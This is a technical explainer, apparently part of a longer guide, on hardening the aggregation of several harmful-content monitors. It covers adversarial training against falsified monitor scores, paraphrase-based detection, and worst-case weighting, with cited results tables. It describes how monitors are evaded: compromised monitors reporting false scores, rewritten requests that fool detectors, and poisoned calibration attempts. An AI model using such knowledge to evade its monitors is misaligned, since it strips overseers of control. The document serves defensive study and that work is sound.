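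An operator who can run several versions of a random rule may not need to draw a new one for each request. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a fixed majority vote over enough versions, drawn once in advance, has an error under attack closely related to that of the random rule. The number of versions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. Because the vote always gives the same answer to the same request, an attacker gains nothing by resending it, and the operator can more easily explain to a user why the system stopped a request.

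## Training an aggregator to withstand attack

In *adversarial training*, the trainer attacks the model while it is learning and adjusts it until it answers correctly on both attacked and ordinary examples. Randomising an aggregator does not do this, because the rules it draws from were fitted without attacks in mind. Researchers developed adversarial training mainly for image classifiers, but it also works for a second-stage model, where an attacked example is a set of scores that includes false ones.

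### Finding the worst false scores

Suppose an aggregator clips every member's logit $s_i$ to between $L$ and $U$, multiplies it by a weight $w_i$ that is zero or positive, and adds a constant $b$. The operator wants it to survive one lying member. This rule is monotone, so on a harmful item the most damaging lie is always the lowest score allowed. If member $i$ reports $L$, the total falls by $w_i(s_i - L)$, and the worst total is

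$$b + \sum_i w_i s_i - \max_i \, w_i (s_i - L).$$

On a harmless item, a compromised monitor does the most damage by reporting the maximum score, $U$, which raises the total by at most $\max_i w_i(U - s_i)$. The operator fits the weights to these worst-case totals instead of the totals from unaltered scores. To allow for $f$ compromised monitors, the operator subtracts the $f$ largest terms on harmful items and adds the $f$ largest on harmless ones. An operator concerned only about silenced monitors can keep the unaltered scores for harmless items.

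The harmful item in the five-monitor example has honest logits of 3, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the floor is −3. With log-odds weights scaled to add up to 1, the honest total is 1.9, but a lie from A, the best monitor, lowers it to −0.4, and the item passes. With equal weights, the honest total is only 1.6, but the worst lie leaves 0.4, and the aggregator still flags the item. Fitting to honest scores therefore favours A, while fitting to the worst totals shifts weight to the other monitors.

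For logistic regression this problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The search for the worst lie is also short, with five cases per item for five members and one liar, and 2,380 for 17 members and four liars.

A trainer can train an aggregator against the lowest possible score without knowing how an attacker would cause it. A false score is a single number with known limits, whatever wording or break-in produced it. Comparable training isn't possible for a guard that reads raw text, because the trainer would need rewrites that keep the harmful meaning, and no search can cover every wording.

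A neural network is harder to train this way than a weighted sum. Unless the network is monotone, the most damaging scores may lie anywhere in the allowed range, and the trainer has to search for them.

### A trained rule for 17 members

Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, trained such a network for servers that combine the answers of separately owned models. Each of $n$ members reports a list of probabilities, one for each class. Up to $f$ of them, always fewer than half, may report anything, and the liars may change from one query to the next, so a member's history is no help. The aim is to find the rule $\psi$ with the smallest

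$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z \in \Gamma_f(x)} \mathbf{1}\{\psi(z) \neq y\}\right].$$

Here $y$ is the correct class of item $x$, and $\Gamma_f(x)$ contains every set of reports in which at least $n-f$ are honest. An item counts as correctly classified only if the rule outputs $y$ for all of those sets.

Medians and trimmed means, the robust averages from the section on compromised monitors, have a different aim, which is to stay close to the average of the honest reports. A counterexample shows why that may not be enough. Here it is with numbers filled in:

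| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Honest average | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Estimate close to it | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The estimate in the last row is only about 0.014 from the honest average, but it changes the answer from class 1 to class 2. A small error can also change the monitors' combined verdict whenever their average score is near the threshold.

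How close is too close depends on how much the honest members disagree. Dhasade and colleagues prove that a trimmed mean, applied to each class separately, gives the same answer as the honest average if the gap between the top two classes is larger than

$$2\sigma\left(\frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right).$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the members' honest probabilities for the class on which they differ most. With 17 members and four liars, the gap has to exceed $5.6\sigma$. If 17 monitors gave an average probability of harm of 0.75, the gap between "harmful" and "harmless" would be 0.5, and the guarantee would hold only if $\sigma$ were below 0.09. Monitors chosen because they detect different things will rarely agree that closely.

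The trained rule has a form known as a *DeepSet*:

$$\phi(z) = \mu\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(z_i)\right).$$

A small network $\rho$ turns each report into a list of numbers, the rule averages the lists, and a second small network $\mu$ turns the average into an answer. Because an average does not depend on the order of its terms, the rule ignores which member sent which report. Training goes as follows:

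1. Take a labelled item and the members' honest reports on it.
2. Choose at random how many members will lie, up to $f$, and which ones.
3. Give the liars random reports and improve the lies in 50 small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the rule's error grows fastest, and every report remains a valid list of probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other liars and keep the most damaging reports found.
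5. Adjust both networks to reduce the error on those reports.

With 17 members and up to four liars, there are 3,213 groups of liars, and 300 random draws per item were enough. After training, a trimmed mean replaces the average inside the network, which limits how far an extreme report can shift the result. Trimming during training as well would have slowed training.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG-News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. Each member was trained on a different, unevenly mixed part of the data. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks, with four of the 17 members sending falsified outputs.

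| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| Trained rule | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

Much of this advantage comes from one attack, a gradient search for false reports much like the one in step 3. Excluding that attack, the trained rule's lead over the best simple rule shrinks from 20 points to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from 22 to 3 on AG-News. An attacker who knows the rule would use a gradient search, so the lead still matters, but it is largest against the kind of attack used in training.

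The gradient search also seems to have missed the worst case. On AG-News, the trained rule was right 83.2% of the time against the search and 77.5% against a much simpler attack, in which the liars name a class unlike the likely answer. The search could have produced those same reports but evidently did not find them. Giving it up to three times as many steps made no difference. The lowest accuracy observed is therefore 77.5%, and the true worst case may be lower.

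### What an undefended network does

Dhasade and colleagues also tested the network with each defence removed. They left the gradient search out of these tests because it would have favoured the versions trained on it. The figures below give worst-case accuracy over the other five attacks, for members whose training data differed more than in the previous table.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
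| Mean | 29.8% | 44.5% |
| Network, no defence | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| Network with trimming only | 35.5% | 55.0% |
| Network with adversarial training only | 35.7% | 54.1% |
| Network with both | 43.0% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the undefended network did 14 points worse than a plain average. An operator who replaces an average with a learned rule fitted only to honest reports may make the system easier to attack. Trimming alone recovered 24 points, slightly more than adversarial training did, and used no simulated attacks. On AG-News, in the less uneven setting, the undefended network reached 76.4% and the fully defended one 77.5%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

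When every member was honest, the trained rule was slightly less accurate than the mean on CIFAR-100, at 79.6% compared with 80.0%. The gap was larger against a rival method that uses another network to clean up the reports before combining them. That method reached 74.1% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on AG-News, compared with 70.5% and 86.2% for the trained rule, but it was also the least robust method in the study. These comparisons don't show how much accuracy was lost to hardening, because the undefended network's accuracy without an attack isn't reported.

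Training took about an hour and a half instead of one to three minutes, which would not trouble most operators.

The rule ignores the order of its inputs, which is a bigger problem for monitors. The network handles a score of 0.9 the same way whichever monitor produced it, so it cannot give A a larger weight than the others or learn to rely on the probe for disguised requests. This is suitable for a large group of similar members, but an operator with five named monitors loses useful information and saves almost no work. There are only 15 ways to choose one or two compromised monitors from five, so a trainer can check them all.

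Small panels are also harder to protect. On CIFAR-100, again with the more uneven data, the trained rule's worst-case accuracy was 50.7% with five adversarial members out of 25 and 33.2% with three out of ten. Part of that difference is due to the larger share of adversarial members in the smaller panel (30% versus 20%).

### Training on altered text

In those experiments, some of the members' reports were false, but their inputs were untouched. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which every detector passes on its true output but someone has altered the text to mislead it. The paper's detector, ARHOCD, is designed to detect hate speech, rumours and extremist posts.

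ARHOCD first uses an LLM to write several paraphrases of the post. This may undo an attack, because an attacker who chose particular words to fool a detector does not control the words in the paraphrases. Five detectors then score the original and every paraphrase, producing a grid with one row per detector and one column per version. Finally, a small network gives each score in the grid its own weight.

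The weights start from a rule of thumb that unsteady scores are less accurate. For a detector whose scores $p$ across the versions have mean $\bar p$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of } (p-y)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\bar p - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful post and 0 for a harmless one. If the second part is the same for all detectors, the steadiest detector is the most accurate. The same reasoning favours versions on which the detectors agree. The starting weight of detector $m$ on version $n$ is a random quantity whose logarithm has the mean

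$$e^{-\beta\sigma_m^2} + e^{-\alpha\sigma_n^2},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set in advance. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the rule of thumb can favour one detector over another by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. The network then refines the weights on labelled data, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point.

Chai and colleagues checked that their detectors had similar average scores, as the rule of thumb requires, but a hijacked detector's average would differ from the others. If it reported zero for every version, its scores would have no variance and it would receive the largest possible starting weight. So would an uncompromised detector that an attack fools on every version. The refinement might correct this, but the experiments included no hijacked detector, so they don't show whether it does.

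Training alternates between two labelled datasets, both including attacked copies of the posts. The detectors train on the first dataset and the weight network trains on the second, each staying fixed while the other trains. The datasets are separate for the same reason as in stacking.

### Where the robustness comes from

The most informative results come from versions of ARHOCD with a part removed. The dataset, PHEME, has 6,425 tweets about news events, which journalists labelled as rumours or non-rumours. The system trained on the three "known" attacks but not on the "new" one.

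| Version | Accuracy, known attacks | Attack success, known | Accuracy, new attack | Attack success, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 85.6% | 10.6% | 82.9% | 13.2% |
| Only the detectors adversarially trained | 84.2% | 11.3% | 82.5% | 13.9% |
| No adversarial training | 81.7% | 13.6% | 79.3% | 16.8% |
| No variance-based starting weights | 84.8% | 11.2% | 82.0% | 14.2% |
| Fixed weights | 84.6% | 11.8% | 81.7% | 14.8% |
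| Most accurate single detector | 78.9% | 14.8% | 69.2% | 26.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 3.9 points against the known attacks and by 3.6 points against the new one. Training only the detectors this way produced 2.5 and 3.2 of those points, respectively, and including the weight network helped a little more. Replacing the learned weights with fixed ones lowered accuracy by about one point in both cases, while using a single detector lowered it by 7 points against the known attacks and 14 against the new one.

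These differences would probably change under an adaptive attack. Chai and colleagues appear to have tested every version on the same altered tweets, so they did not tailor the attacks to each version's weaknesses.

In a separate experiment, the most successful of four attacks got past an ordinary detector 75% of the time. Averaging that detector's scores equally over the reworded versions cut this to 32%, and also averaging over all five detectors cut it to 20%. A competing system that weighted its detectors with a trained second-stage model let 27% through, and rewording the input reduced the attack's success more than any choice of weights did.

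*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018), an older study of image classifiers, seems at first to count against hardening members separately. It trained two networks as a single model, with every simulated attack aimed at their joint answer. The pair was more robust than two networks that were adversarially trained separately and then averaged, and more robust than one network of the same total size. Accuracy on unattacked images fell by roughly ten points, as it did for all the adversarially trained models.

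The two studies mostly agree. In both, the training changed the members themselves, and the combining rule mattered less. Grefenstette and colleagues tried a network that chose the weights for each image, and it performed about as well as a plain average. They add that members should train against attacks on the whole system, since those are the attacks it will face. Dbouk and Shanbhag reached the same conclusion about randomised ensembles.

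Training the aggregator works well against false reports from hijacked monitors but poorly against disguised requests. When an attacker replaces the outputs of four of 17 monitors, the other 13 still provide correct evidence, which a better aggregation rule can recover. Hardening the individual monitors would not help, because the attacker replaces their outputs anyway. When an attacker instead rewrites a request to mislead the monitors, their scores may no longer contain the evidence, and the aggregator cannot recover it.

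Many operators buy monitors that they cannot retrain, so they can train only the aggregator. Chai and colleagues tested this situation by freezing the detectors and training only the weight network, which was less robust than training both.

### Weights for the worst single failure

An operator with only a few monitors can plan for failure without a neural network. The operator can choose the weights that give the highest detection rate after the most damaging single failure, rather than the usual weights, which maximise average accuracy.

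In an invented example, five monitors give scores with a standard deviation of 1 and independent errors. Harmless items score 0 on average for every monitor. Harmful items average 3 for monitor A and 1.5 for each of the other four. An attack makes one monitor score harmful requests as if they were harmless, and leaves its scores on ordinary traffic alone, so a threshold that flags 1% of harmless items keeps doing so. If $\mu_j$ is monitor $j$'s average on harmful items, the detection rate after losing monitor $i$ is

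$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_{j \neq i} w_j \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}} - 2.33\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The worst-case choice is the set of weights that makes the smallest of the five detection rates as large as possible.

| A's weight relative to each other monitor's | All sound | A lost | One weaker monitor lost |
|---|---|---|---|
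| 2 (best without an attack) | 97.2% | 41.9% | 91.7% |
| 1 (equal weights) | 95.5% | 63.9% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 (best for the worst single failure) | 90.5% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

In the last row, the best monitor has the smallest weight. Its scores on harmful items are twice as high as the others', so at half their weight it contributes as much to the total as each of them does, and an attacker gains the same from disabling any one of the five monitors.

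Compared with the usual weights, equal weights raise the worst-case result by 22 points and lower the result in ordinary use by 1.7 points. The last row raises the worst case by only 8 more points and lowers ordinary use by another 5. Which row is best overall depends on the share of harmful requests that come from someone able to disable whichever monitor matters most. Equal weights do better than the usual ones when that share passes about 7%, and the last row does better than equal weights when it passes about 38%.

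Yes-or-no votes allow fewer compromises. In the earlier example with five voting monitors, only three rules are available, and the simple majority performs best in the worst case. Its false positive rate is 11.0%, compared with 8.3% for the log-odds weights.

This approach treats every failure as equally likely. If A is very hard to fool, the weights in the last row waste the operator's best monitor to guard against something that will not happen. The operator can fix this by taking the minimum only over failures that testers have been able to cause. If testers could fool the four weaker monitors but never A, the best weight for A would be 2.7 times each of the others', more than it gets without any attack.

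The nearest published method fits the weights to attacks on the input. Li and Li, working on Android malware, froze the trained networks and adjusted the weights to reduce the sum of the error on ordinary apps and the error under the most damaging of several simulated attacks. In their analysis, if the networks' errors were uncorrelated, the best weights would be inversely proportional to each network's squared error on attacked apps. Two networks with squared errors of 1 and 4 on attacked apps would get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, regardless of their errors on ordinary apps.

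Li and Li also derive that, whatever the weights, when the errors of $l$ members tend in the same direction, the combined squared error cannot fall below the best member's error divided by $l$. There is no corresponding upper bound, so if all the members fail badly under an attack, the combination may too.

### Attacks missing from the tests

Each of these methods faced the attack it was designed for and little else.

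| Attack | Dhasade and colleagues | Chai and colleagues | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports from members | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Altered inputs | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| Corrupted training data | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The gap in the first column matters most for text monitors. An aggregator trained with a few monitors giving false outputs learns that the majority is usually right. If an attacker then rewrites a harmful text so that three of five monitors fail to flag it, the aggregator may discard the two correct alarms because of that training.

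An operator could train the aggregator against rewritten requests and false monitor scores together. Testers' recorded attempts supply the scores that each monitor gave to rewritten requests, including requests that several monitors missed. For each set of scores, the trainer can also apply the most damaging false score from any one monitor, which adds only five cases per request when there are five monitors. The trainer should exclude requests that every monitor scored low, because no weights can separate them from harmless traffic and fitting to them would lower the threshold for everyone.

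Training on recorded attacks also lets an outsider influence the weights. Someone who submits many attempts that fool one monitor will cause training to lower that monitor's weight, even if it is the best defence against the attack they intend to use later. The safeguards for calibration data, such as refitting without each contributor's items, apply to this data too.

The figures for the two newer systems don't show how they would perform at the false positive rates that monitoring requires. Dhasade and colleagues measured accuracy across several classes, and more than a third of the tweets in PHEME are rumours. An operator who tries adversarial training should reset the threshold on ordinary traffic before comparing the new rule with the old one.
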